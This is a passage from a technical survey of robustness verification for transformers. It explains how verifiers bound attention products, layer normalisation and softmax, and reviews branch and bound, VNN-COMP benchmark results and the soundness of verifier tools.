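Planes discard the fact that q and k come from the same pixels until the verifier substitutes the pixels back in. A zonotope keeps this information from the start. With p₁ = 0.5e₁ and p₂ = 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ lie between −1 and 1, the product in the two-pixel example is

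(0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂)(0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂) = 0.25e₁² − 0.25e₂².

The terms with e₁e₂ cancel. Since the square of each unknown lies between 0 and 1, the product's exact range is −0.25 to 0.25. As with uncertain edges, an ordinary zonotope must replace the squared terms with new unknowns, so the bounds for later layers can't account for how this score depends on the pixels.

Examining every pair of unknowns is also slow, since 1,000 unknowns form about 500,000 pairs. A faster method adds up the absolute values of the coefficients in each factor and multiplies the two sums. Here that gives 1 · 1 = 1, which is no better than the bound from intervals.

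*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a zonotope verifier with rules for dot products and softmax. Its main innovation is the multi-norm zonotope, which can limit a group of unknowns jointly as well as one by one. For example, if e₁ and e₂ vary independently between −1 and 1, 3e₁ + 4e₂ can be as large as 7. If a Euclidean limit on the attack requires e₁² + e₂² ≤ 1, the maximum is 5. An ordinary zonotope can't express that constraint. The extension makes no difference for the pixel box, where every pixel varies independently.

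Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT certified average radii 28 times as large as the previous best method did. They also certified long texts against an attacker who could replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. But Huang and colleagues write that DeepT is faster than the backward method of Shi, Zhang and colleagues but doesn't certify more. The two comparisons probably use different baselines, because Shi, Zhang and colleagues also published a faster variant that replaces part of the backward substitution with a forward pass.

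An exact method can encode the products without approximating them. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) wrote them as quadratic constraints in a mixed-integer program and used it to compute the maximum robustness of transformers for a lane departure warning system. Their models use sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative to softmax, so the method doesn't directly cover standard transformers. Solving such programs also scales worse than propagating linear bounds.

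### From one word to every pixel

Liu, Zhang and Zhao, like Huang and colleagues, tested their methods only on text, and the results may not carry over to images. In most of these tests, the attacker perturbs a single word vector. If a text has 16 tokens and one of them varies, the first attention layer computes 256 scores per head. Of these, 225 don't change, and 30 are products of an uncertain factor and a constant, so they are linear. Only the perturbed token's score with itself is a product of two uncertain quantities. If every pixel of an image with 16 tokens may change, all 256 scores are products of two uncertain quantities.

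Huang and colleagues reply that their method does handle this case, because in models with two or more layers, a change to one word reaches every position from the second layer on. But they left out tests with more than three perturbed words because the certified radii would have been too small for a useful comparison.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* tested new softmax bounds on handwritten-digit classifiers with self-attention but kept the existing linear bounds for products. Shi, Jin and colleagues ran DeepT on four small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε = 1/255. They first removed the images that plain linear bound propagation could certify and those for which an attack succeeded. Of the remaining 300 images, DeepT certified 2, while α,β-CROWN certified 22 using tuned linear bounds and no case splitting.

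Neither number is high, but only difficult images remained in the comparison. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the planes that bound products, because α,β-CROWN also tunes the slopes of its ReLU relaxations. Splitting the range of a query or key into smaller pieces would narrow the gaps further.

### Division by an uncertain deviation

A verifier can break layer normalisation into six steps:

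1. Subtract the mean of the entries. This is linear and therefore exact.
2. Square each entry, and enclose the square between a tangent and a chord, the straight line that joins the ends of the curve.
3. Average the squares and add the small constant that prevents division by zero. This is linear.
4. Take the inverse square root, again using a tangent and a chord.
5. Multiply each centred entry by the result, using the four planes.
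6. Apply the learned scale and shift, which is linear.

The earlier token with entries x and −x, where x lies between 0.5 and 1.5, shows how the errors build up. Leaving out the small constant, the true value of its first normalised entry is 1, and the interval bound was 3. With linear bounds, the average square v = x² is at least 2x − 1, which is the tangent at x = 1. The inverse square root r is at most 2.17 − 0.67v, which is the chord. Combining the two gives

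r ≤ 2.83 − 1.33x.

Since r lies between 0.67 and 2, the two upper planes for the product xr are

2x + 0.5r − 1 ≤ 0.42 + 1.33x ≤ 2.42  
0.67x + 1.5r − 1 ≤ 3.25 − 1.33x ≤ 2.58

In the plane halfway between them, x cancels and the bound is 1.83. Adjustable planes therefore help with division too, but the best of these bounds is still 83 per cent too high. A typical transformer performs the operation twice in every layer, and the excess from each one widens the input ranges of the next.

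The bounds get much worse if x can be zero, because only the small constant keeps the inverse square root finite. With a constant of 0.00001, a common choice, the upper limit on r is about 316, although the normalised entries always lie between −1 and 1. This helps explain why Shi, Zhang and colleagues could certify far larger perturbations after they removed the division.

Many researchers have since tested their verifiers on models without the division in layer normalisation. Liu, Zhang and Zhao subtract the mean in their standard transformers but don't compute the variance. The contest's vision transformers use batch normalisation instead. Either change makes normalisation linear, so the verifier can handle it exactly. But most vision transformers in ordinary use keep layer normalisation, so success on these test models overstates what the same verifiers could prove about a standard design.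 Verifiers can sometimes handle the division, though. Shi, Jin and colleagues list squares and square roots among the operations in their own small vision transformers, which suggests that those models kept the division.

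## How is softmax bounded?

The planes that bound products of queries and keys give the verifier an interval for each attention score. In a row of K tokens, it knows that score s_j lies between l_j and u_j. Working backwards from the margin, the verifier can summarise the effect of each token's value by a coefficient c_j. It then needs a lower bound on the weighted sum

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c_K w_K, where w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_l exp(s_l) is the softmax weight of token j.

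Suppose three tokens have coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and every score lies between 0 and 0.693, so every exponential lies between 1 and 2. If the scores are equal, each weight is 1/3 and the weighted sum of the coefficients is 1. The lowest sum that scores in this range can produce is 0.75, but most methods return a lower bound smaller than that.

### Exponential, sum and reciprocal

Shi, Zhang and colleagues split softmax into operations that a verifier can already handle. They bound each exponential below by a tangent and above by a chord, then add these bounds to bound the sum. They bound the reciprocal of the sum in the same way, and use planes to bound the product of that reciprocal and the exponential.

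In the example, this loses precision even with plain intervals. The sum of the three exponentials lies between 3 and 6, so its reciprocal lies between 1/6 and 1/3, and each weight lies between 1/6 and 2/3. The lower bound on the weighted sum is then 1/6 + 2/6 = 0.5. But no weight can be as low as 1/6, because the token's own exponential would have to be both 1 in the numerator and 2 in the denominator.

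### Score differences

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(s₁) removes this conflict:

w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + exp(s₃ − s₁))

Bonaert and colleagues use this form, which also avoids the final multiplication, in their zonotope verifier DeepT. In the example, each exponential of a difference lies between 0.5 and 2, so each weight lies between 1/5 and 1/2. This is the exact range of a single weight, and it raises the lower bound to 0.2 + 2 · 0.2 = 0.6.

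This form helps zonotopes more than intervals, because unknowns shared by two scores can cancel in the difference. DeepT also requires the weights to add up to 1. The bound of 0.6 assumes w₂ = w₃ = 0.2, so w₁ would have to be 0.6, but its maximum is 0.5. With the weights adding up to 1, the worst case is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bound rises to 0.7. Softmax cannot produce even these weights, because w₁ reaches 0.5 only when both other exponentials equal 1, which makes w₂ and w₃ 0.25 each.

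### Curved bounds and their tangents

Linear bounds on each step have another weakness, because the error of one step widens the input range of the next. For example, if the score difference between two tokens lies between −2 and 2, the constant upper bound on the first weight is 0.88. When the scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5, and the step-by-step linear upper bound is 0.91, which is looser than the constant one.

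Wei, Wu and colleagues, in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, avoid some of this error by keeping the bounds curved for as long as possible. They need lower bounds that are convex and upper bounds that are concave, so that an optimiser can handle them. Their first pair keeps the exponentials and the reciprocal but uses the true curve instead of a straight line wherever its curvature allows. Their second pair starts from the logarithm of the weight,

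log w₁ = s₁ − log( exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K) ).

The last term, called log-sum-exp, is a convex function of the scores. With two tokens and equal scores, the first pair gives an upper bound of 0.79 and the second gives 0.67. Wei, Wu and colleagues proved that the log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the other upper bound. They proved the same for the lower bounds only in the two-token case.

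For use in CROWN, they replace each curve by a tangent plane, so the verifier makes a linear approximation only once instead of at every step. For the three-token example, with the planes touching the curves at the middle of the score intervals, the lower bounds on the weighted sum are:

| Bound on each weight | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Linear at every step | 0.49 |
| Tangent to the exponential-reciprocal curve | 0.67 |
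| Tangent to the log-sum-exp curve | 0.72 |
| Log-sum-exp curve itself | 0.749 |

The curve itself is almost exact here, but using it requires a convex solver.

Wei and colleagues tested the tangent planes on three self-attention networks that they had trained on adversarial examples to classify handwritten digits. The table shows the share of 500 test images that they certified when each pixel could change by up to 5/256. The last column gives results for a version of the log-sum-exp bound that measures all scores relative to the one with the highest midpoint.

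| Network | Accuracy | Linear at every step | Exponential-reciprocal | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.2% | 67.8% | 79.2% | 81.2% |
| Medium | 98.2% | 30.0% | 62.4% | 71.6% |
| Large | 99% | 13.0% | 29.4% | 41.2% |

On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gain was at most about two percentage points. No bound was always best. Across all the digit tests, the version in the last column certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and all four methods together certified 2,628.

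The curved bounds also apply when softmax is the last step of a network and the property concerns the predicted probabilities. For an ensemble of five digit classifiers, Wei and colleagues bounded the worst average negative log-likelihood, which is high when the correct class gets a low probability. The average was 0.105 on unchanged images. With pixel changes of up to 4/256, the step-by-step bounds gave an upper limit of 0.726, and the log-sum-exp bounds lowered it to 0.690. Average time per image rose from 11 to 92 seconds, though they used a general-purpose solver that they had not adapted to the problem.

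### Planes through a corner

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) derives a plane for softmax directly. A token's weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so it is lowest when its own score is at its lower limit and the others are at their upper limits. The lower plane passes through the true weight at this corner. Its slope for each score is the smaller of the slope of softmax at the corner and the slope of the chord along that edge of the box. The verifier can compute each slope separately, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the number of tokens.

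In the three-token example, these planes give the exact minimum, 0.75, but the bound isn't always exact. With a fourth token whose coefficient is 3, the planes give 1.11, while the true minimum is 1.17.

On three-layer models for film reviews, GaLileo certified average radii up to 9 per cent larger than those from the method of Shi, Zhang and colleagues. On six-layer models for Yelp reviews, its radii were 1.5 to 2.9 times as large, with similar running times. The improvement is less reliable with zonotopes, which need parallel upper and lower planes. On Yelp models, the zonotope version certified larger radii than DeepT at three and twelve layers, but smaller radii at six layers for two of the three norms.

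A simpler option is to bound how fast softmax can change. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses the fact that the weights move at most half as far as the scores in Euclidean distance.

### Why the minimum lies at a corner

All these methods bound the individual weights first and use the coefficients only afterwards. Vertex-Softmax (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi) instead finds the exact minimum of the weighted sum for the given coefficients.

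Let y_j = exp(s_j), which lies between L_j = exp(l_j) and U_j = exp(u_j). The weighted sum becomes a ratio:

R = (c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K)

Now hold every y fixed except y_i. Let A be the sum of the other terms in the numerator and D the sum of the other terms in the denominator. Then

R = (c_i y_i + A) / (y_i + D),

and its derivative with respect to y_i is

(c_i D − A) / (y_i + D)².

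The denominator is positive and the numerator doesn't contain y_i, so the derivative has the same sign over the whole interval. R therefore always rises, always falls or stays constant as y_i increases, so moving y_i to one of its two limits doesn't increase R.

We can start from any point where R is lowest and move y₁ to one of its limits without raising R, then do the same for y₂, and so on. After K moves, every y_j is at one of its limits and R is still at its minimum, so at least one corner of the box attains the minimum. This was already known for ratios of linear functions. Checking every corner would still take 2ᴷ evaluations of R, which is 65,536 for 16 tokens.

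### Why sorting leaves K + 1 candidates

Let ρ be the minimum of R. For any allowed values of y,

R − ρ = Σ_j (c_j − ρ)y_j / Σ_j y_j.

This is never negative, so the sum in the numerator is never negative either, and it equals 0 wherever R is lowest. A point that minimises R therefore also minimises Σ_j (c_j − ρ)y_j. Each term of this sum contains only one of the unknowns, so each can be minimised separately:

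- If c_j < ρ, the term is lowest at y_j = U_j.
- If c_j > ρ, the term is lowest at y_j = L_j.
- If c_j = ρ, the term is 0 whatever y_j is.

So the tokens with small coefficients take their upper limits and those with large coefficients take their lower limits. ρ isn't known in advance, but the verifier can sort the tokens by coefficient and try every place where the switch from upper to lower limits could occur. With K tokens, there are K + 1 places, including the two ends.

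In the three-token example, the coefficients are already in order:

| Tokens at their upper limit | Exponentials | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| First | 2, 1, 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| First two | 2, 2, 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| All | 2, 2, 2 | 6/6 = 1 |

The minimum is 0.75, and only the first coefficient lies below it, as the argument requires.

With running totals, each candidate takes little computation, so most of the time goes to sorting, and the running time grows roughly as K log K. For 16 tokens, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured 0.0004 seconds for this method and 0.11 seconds for trying every corner. The two methods' answers agreed to within 0.0000005.

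### From one row to a margin

Vertex-CROWN builds this calculation into a verifier for the whole network:

1. Use CROWN to compute an interval for every attention score.
2. Find a lower bound on each value's contribution to the margin and use it as the coefficient c_j.
3. Compute the exact minimum for each row of each attention head, and add these minima to a lower bound on the rest of the margin.

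The second step is sound because softmax weights are never negative, so replacing a contribution with a smaller number can't raise the total. But the step turns the values into constants and so loses their dependence on the pixels, which ordinary CROWN partly preserves. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore also tested a hybrid that runs both methods and keeps the higher bound for each rival class.

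### Results on digits and clothing

The first image tests used small networks that divide handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into patches, apply one attention layer and end with a linear classifier. The binary networks only distinguish 0 from 1. These are the shares certified among correctly classified images, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1:

| Network | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
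| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Binary, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Binary, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains on the binary task are large, but telling 0 from 1 is one of the easiest problems in image recognition. With all ten digits, most images remain uncertified.

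CROWN is also a weak baseline at large ε. For the binary network with 16 tokens and ε = 0.05, its average lower bound on the margin was −74.5, compared with −2.1 for Vertex-CROWN. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that linear softmax bounds can be looser than constant ones. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared Vertex-Softmax with the log-sum-exp bounds only on artificial problems, where the difference was smaller. With four tokens, Vertex-Softmax certified 18.0 per cent of 600 random cases, compared with 12.8 per cent for the log-sum-exp bounds. With 32 or more tokens, neither certified any.

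They then tested the hybrid on networks with one full transformer block, including the residual connection and the feedforward part. The figures below are certified accuracies, averaged over five trained networks with 100 test images each. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | ε | CROWN | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, four heads | 70.8% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
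| Fashion-MNIST, four heads | 70.8% | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four heads | 70.8% | 0.03 | 0% | 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two heads | 67.2% | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 34.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The hybrid helps less here because the feedforward part adds its own errors. It is also slower, taking 1.13 seconds per image on a similar block for MNIST, while CROWN took 0.11. The softmax calculation took only about 0.0002 seconds of the hybrid's time, and nearly all the rest went into computing the score intervals, the coefficients and the bounds for later layers.

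### Comparison with tuned bounds and case splitting

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared Vertex-CROWN with branch and bound and with α-CROWN, the version of CROWN with tuned slopes. The tests used small attention blocks, and branch and bound had 600 seconds per case:

| Test | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens of length 16, ε = 0.05 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
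| 4 tokens of length 32, ε = 0.03 | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Block with residual connection, ε = 0.03 | 41.0% | not tested | 33.7% |
| Block with residual connection, ε = 0.05 | 6.7% | not tested | 16.3% |

Vertex-CROWN took less than 0.1 seconds per case, α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound took several minutes. The first two rows cover only 24 artificial cases each, so 62.5 per cent is 15 cases and 50 per cent is 12. Branch and bound left 10 of the 24 cases in the first row undecided and stopped with an error on 2, so it might have certified more with extra time. The third row shows that an exact softmax step doesn't guarantee the best overall bound. α-CROWN keeps some of the dependence that Vertex-CROWN discards, and this mattered more at the smaller ε.

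### What score intervals leave out

In the three-token example, any sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score intervals must allow for exponentials of 2, 1 and 1, so it can't improve on the bound of 0.75. A higher bound requires information about how the scores depend on each other or on the values. If the three scores were always equal, for example, the weighted sum would always be 1, but Vertex-Softmax would still return 0.75.

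A link between a score and a value can matter just as much. Suppose the first of two tokens has an exponential y between 1 and 2 and the coefficient y − 2, while the second has the exponential 1 and the coefficient 0. The first token's coefficient is lowest when its score is lowest. Vertex-Softmax combines the lowest coefficient, −1, with the highest weight, 2/3, which occur at different values of y, and returns −0.67. The true minimum is −0.5, at y = 1. Adding up the minima of separate rows causes a similar loss, because different rows may reach their minima on different images.

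*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) keeps some of this information by computing score differences with polynomial zonotopes before applying a log-sum-exp form of softmax. The resulting weights all share the same unknowns, so they aren't treated as independent when one is later subtracted from another.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured the remaining errors on attention problems small enough to search with a fine grid. With a single attention row, switching from the log-sum-exp bounds to the exact softmax calculation raised the lower bound by 0.048, but it was still 0.205 below the minimum on the grid. Treating the scores as independent caused 0.048 of this gap, and replacing the values by constants caused the other 0.157.

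## Which vision transformers can be verified from input to output?

For colour photographs in which every pixel may vary, verifiers have succeeded mainly with vision transformers of one to three layers and pixel changes of 1/255. Most of this progress comes from branch and bound. Linear bounds on products, exponentials and divisions are loose when their inputs have wide ranges, and branch and bound tightens the bounds by splitting those ranges.

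### Splitting any number that feeds a nonlinear step

GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues built into α,β-CROWN, can split any intermediate value that feeds a nonlinear operation, at any point, whereas in a ReLU network the verifier splits the input of a ReLU at zero. In a vision transformer, these values include the entries of queries and keys, the attention scores and the softmax weights. The rest of the search is standard branch and bound with optimized linear bounds. The verifier keeps a pool of unproved cases, each with its own limits on the intermediate values. It takes a case from the pool, chooses a value x with limits l and u and a point p between them, and bounds the margin separately for x in [l, p] and x in [p, u]. Any case that still lacks a positive lower bound returns to the pool.

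A graphics processor handles many of these cases at once. To save time, GenBaB doesn't recompute the bounds on the other hidden numbers after a split. The split therefore tightens the bounds only on operations that take x as a direct input, though the verifier also adds the condition x ≤ p or x ≥ p to the bound calculation as a penalty term. One split can still tighten the bounds on many operations. With 16 tokens, for example, each query entry is a factor in 16 products, so splitting it tightens the bounds on all of them.

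The two-pixel token from the discussion of products shows the effect. Its query is q = p₁ + p₂ and its key is k = p₁ − p₂, where each pixel lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The score qk never exceeds 0.25, but the best mixture of the two upper planes gives a bound of 1. Splitting lowers it:

| Splits | Cases | Upper bound on qk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| q at 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| q and k at 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
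| Also at ±0.5, where q and k have the same sign | 10 | 0.25 |

The final bound is exact because the maximum occurs at q = k = 0.5 and at q = k = −0.5. The splits have made both points corners of smaller rectangles, and the planes touch the product at corners. In general, halving the range of one factor only halves the average gap. A real attention layer has thousands of products, too many for the verifier to check ten cases for each.

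### Where to split and which number to choose

The middle of a range is not always the best place to split it. Suppose the input of an exponential lies between −2 and 2, and the verifier encloses the curve between a chord and the tangent at the midpoint. The area between the two lines is 11.05. Splitting at 0 reduces the total area to 3.35, while splitting at 0.6 reduces it to 2.56, because the curve bends more on the right.

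GenBaB computes such points before it verifies any image. For each nonlinear operation in the model, it goes through pairs of limits l and u between −5 and 5 and stores the point p that leaves the smallest total area between the lines. For operations with two inputs, it uses the volume between the planes. If a number feeds several operations, GenBaB adds up their areas or volumes. During verification, it looks up the closest stored pair and uses the middle if it finds no valid point. Computing the points took 746 seconds for a vision transformer, but GenBaB does this only once per model.

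For a product on its own, the midpoint is the best place to split a factor's range. The volume between the upper and lower planes is proportional to the square of each factor's range, so splitting one range into fractions t and 1 − t gives two parts whose combined volume is t² + (1 − t)² of the original. This is smallest at t = 1/2.

The verifier must also decide which of many thousands of numbers to split. Computing the new margin bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. It updates the operations directly after the candidate x, which gives a bound of the form

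margin ≥ A·x + c.

The verifier has already computed bounds on x in terms of the pixels to find l and u. GenBaB substitutes those stored bounds for x, skipping the layers in between, and computes an estimate. BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, drops the term A·x instead of following it back to the pixels.

Shi, Jin and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on twelve feedforward networks with smooth activation functions, using 100 difficult images for each network. Tuned bounds without splitting verified 271 of the 1,200 cases. Splitting in the middle with a generalised form of BaBSR raised this to 361. The new selection rule raised it to 531 and the precomputed split points to 558, so the selection rule mattered much more than the exact position of the split.

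### Results on four small vision transformers

Shi, Jin and colleagues also ran GenBaB on their four small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, using the same 300 difficult images as in their comparison with DeepT. They allowed up to 300 seconds per image on one graphics card.

| Layers and heads | Images left | No splitting | ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
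| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Splitting verifies eleven times as many of these images, but nearly all of the gain comes from splitting the ReLUs in the feedforward parts. Splitting products, exponentials and the other operations adds only seven images. For ReLU splits, the new selection rule and an existing one, FSB, verified the same number of images on each model. These results give little evidence that splitting queries and keys is the right way to verify attention.

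The four models above used ReLU, but standard vision transformers usually use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that stays nonlinear after a split. General splitting may therefore matter more for them. GenBaB raised the number of verified images from 24 to 74 at ε = 2/255 on an image classifier with convolutions, residual connections and GELU, but Shi, Jin and colleagues didn't test a vision transformer with GELU.

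Another test used the three self-attention networks for handwritten digits that Wei and colleagues had trained for their softmax bounds. The figures are images verified out of 500 at ε = 0.02, and the last column counts images for which no attack succeeded:

| Network | Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | GenBaB | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
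| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

GenBaB leaves 13 images unresolved on the small network and 250 on the large one. The large network is also the only one where Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds beat α,β-CROWN without splitting. Combining better softmax bounds with splitting would be a natural next step, and Shi, Jin and colleagues note that their search works with any linear relaxation.

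### The contest benchmark

VNN-COMP, the annual verification contest, has included a vision transformer benchmark since 2023. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it, based on the work on GenBaB. It consists of two CIFAR-10 classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters:

| | Coarser patches | Finer patches |
|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
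| ε during training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the interval-bound loss | 0 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

Both use batch normalisation, and a tool has 100 seconds per image to prove robustness at ε = 1/255.

The team chose the images as it did for the four models above. It discarded images on which an attack with 1,000 random starting points succeeded and images that a plain CROWN-style method could easily verify. It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each model.

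This selection makes the scores hard to compare with certified accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack succeeds on 80 of these and plain CROWN certifies another 320, which leaves 200. A tool that certifies 84 of those 200 scores 42 per cent. Adding the 320 images that plain CROWN certifies gives a certified accuracy of 404 out of 1,000, or 40.4 per cent. A tool that certifies only the same 320 images as plain CROWN would have a certified accuracy of 32 per cent but a score of zero.

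The selection also makes wrong proofs hard to notice. A broken tool that declared every property true would rarely contradict a known counterexample, because the team removed nearly all the images that have one. The benchmark measures how much more a verifier can prove than plain CROWN, but a good score is not evidence that the verifier is sound.

### Results since 2023

Seven tools competed in the benchmark's first year, but only α,β-CROWN and Marabou entered for the vision transformers, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. Marabou's answers were unreliable. The version in the contest computed linear bounds and then passed the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which sometimes reported "infeasible" when a counterexample should have existed. As in the exact encodings for graph networks,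 a wrong "infeasible" leads to a false proof. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem.

In 2024, α,β-CROWN verified 84 of the 200 images and NeuralSAT verified 11. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists no other tool that solved an instance, and it lists no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's rate of 42 per cent is about half GenBaB's rate on the four models in the original experiments. One of the contest models has an extra layer, and the time limit is a third as long, but the results don't show how much each difference contributed to the lower rate.

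That year the organisers divided the contest into two tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. The vision transformers were in the extended track in both 2024 and 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that only two of the seven tools evaluated, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, entered for the vision transformers, and both also entered for every other benchmark. NeuralSAT, which had verified 11 images the year before, entered only for the regular track.

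A team whose tool can't process softmax has little reason to vote for a benchmark that needs it, but the votes are only indirect evidence of what the tools can do, since a team's tool may support attention and the team may still prefer other benchmarks. The number of free inputs may also matter. The cGAN benchmark, which includes vision transformers but has only five inputs, stayed in the regular track, and three tools solved all 21 of its instances in 2025.

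The contest reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 all list the same two models. Keeping them makes it easier to compare tools over time, but the benchmark didn't move towards larger models in those years.

### Discarding parts of the input range

For the 2025 contest, the α,β-CROWN team added a technique called Clip-and-Verify. When a bound fails to prove the property for all the inputs in a case, it often still proves it for some of them. The verifier can discard those inputs and compute tighter bounds for the rest.

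The two-unit network from the first section shows the principle. Linear bound propagation gave m ≥ 0.5 − x₁ on the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The minimum of this bound is −0.5, so it proves nothing about the whole square, but it does prove that the margin is positive wherever x₁ < 0.5. Only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remain. On this strip, the inputs of both ReLUs lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2, and the new upper lines give

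m ≥ 1.7 − 1.6x₁ ≥ 0.1.

This proves the property without splitting a ReLU.

Clip-and-Verify can tighten the limits on hidden numbers in this way whether the verifier splits inputs or neurons. Kaulen and colleagues report that it reduced both problem size and running time by more than 50 per cent for neural networks that certify the stability of a control system. Those problems have few inputs. In an image with 3,072 free values, each pixel contributes so little to the bound that one inequality may not narrow the range of any pixel. Any gain on vision transformers would then have to come mainly from tighter limits on hidden numbers, and the result for control systems doesn't show how large that gain would be.

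### Training models that can be verified

All the CIFAR-10 vision transformers above went through adversarial training. At each training step, an attack searches for a harmful change to the image within the allowed range, and the model then learns from the changed image. Shi, Jin and colleagues used seven attack steps per image. They argue that ordinarily trained networks cannot be verified unless ε is much smaller, because tiny changes can already alter their predictions, which makes the property to be proved false.

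Adversarial training makes more properties true, but it doesn't directly make them easier to prove. The interval-bound loss is meant to make proofs easier. During training, the program also computes interval bounds on the class scores over the whole pixel box and penalises the model if the worst scores within those bounds would give a wrong prediction. This encourages weights that keep the ranges of hidden numbers narrow, which tightens the planes around products and leaves fewer ReLUs unstable.

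Splitting can't always make up for loose initial bounds. On two of eight digit classifiers with smooth activation functions, GenBaB verified no more images than the same verifier without splitting. Shi, Jin and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds that were too loose, possibly because nobody had considered robustness when training those networks.

How much the interval-bound loss reduces accuracy is hard to determine from the contest models. The model trained with it is 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the other, but it also has smaller patches and one more layer, and was trained with a smaller ε. Any of these differences could mask a drop in accuracy. Measuring the effect would require training the same architecture with and without the loss. Both models misclassify about four in ten unchanged images, so their certified accuracy can't exceed roughly 60 per cent even with a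 perfect verifier.

### False proofs and rounding errors

Comparing a verifier's results with an attack's can reveal false proofs. In a published result for one digit classifier, Marabou had verified 96 of 100 images. Shi, Jin and colleagues attacked the same images and succeeded on 8, so at most 92 could be robust and at least 4 of the proofs were wrong.

This check works only for counterexamples that an attack can find. SoundnessBench, introduced in the first section, avoids this limitation by training networks to have known counterexamples that attacks usually miss. Brix and colleagues refer to this approach for testing soundness on vision transformers, since their own benchmark can't do so. A version of SoundnessBench joined the regular track in 2025. Every instance in it had a counterexample, so any claimed proof was probably due to a bug. But its network contained only linear layers,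 convolutions and ReLUs, so a tool could pass this test and still have an error in the code that bounds softmax or products.

Rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. In 2025 the organisers found, for the first time, inputs that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results. In one, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on their own machine. In the other, they also accepted counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of doing so.

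The choice affects proofs as well as counterexamples. Suppose one tool claims a proof and another submits an input that gives a margin of 0.0000004 on the organisers' machine. Under the strict rule, the proof stands, but with the tolerance, the input counts as a counterexample and the first tool loses 150 points. Allowing the tolerance raised the number of results counted as wrong from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. NNV and nnenum also swapped places in the ranking.

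A tool can also score highly when its answers contradict another tool's. On a benchmark of 200 CIFAR-100 images, NNV claimed 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN submitted 29 counterexamples, so the two tools gave opposite answers for at least 19 images. NNV still received the top score on this benchmark under the strict rule, with no penalty. One of the methods NNV used in the contest gives only probabilistic guarantees, so not all of NNV's answers count as proofs in the sense used here.

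A tool could avoid part of this problem by requiring the margin to exceed a small positive threshold rather than zero, or by accounting for rounding in all its bounds. PyRAT's developers say it does the latter. Kaulen and colleagues have a more ambitious long-term goal of requiring every tool to output a proof that others can check. That would protect against bugs in the search, but the checker would still have to use the same arithmetic as the deployed network.

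### The distance to a standard model

ViT-Base, a common standard vision transformer, has about 86 million parameters, more than 1,100 times as many as either contest model. The differences that matter to a verifier are these, leaving class tokens aside:

| | Contest model, finer patches | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
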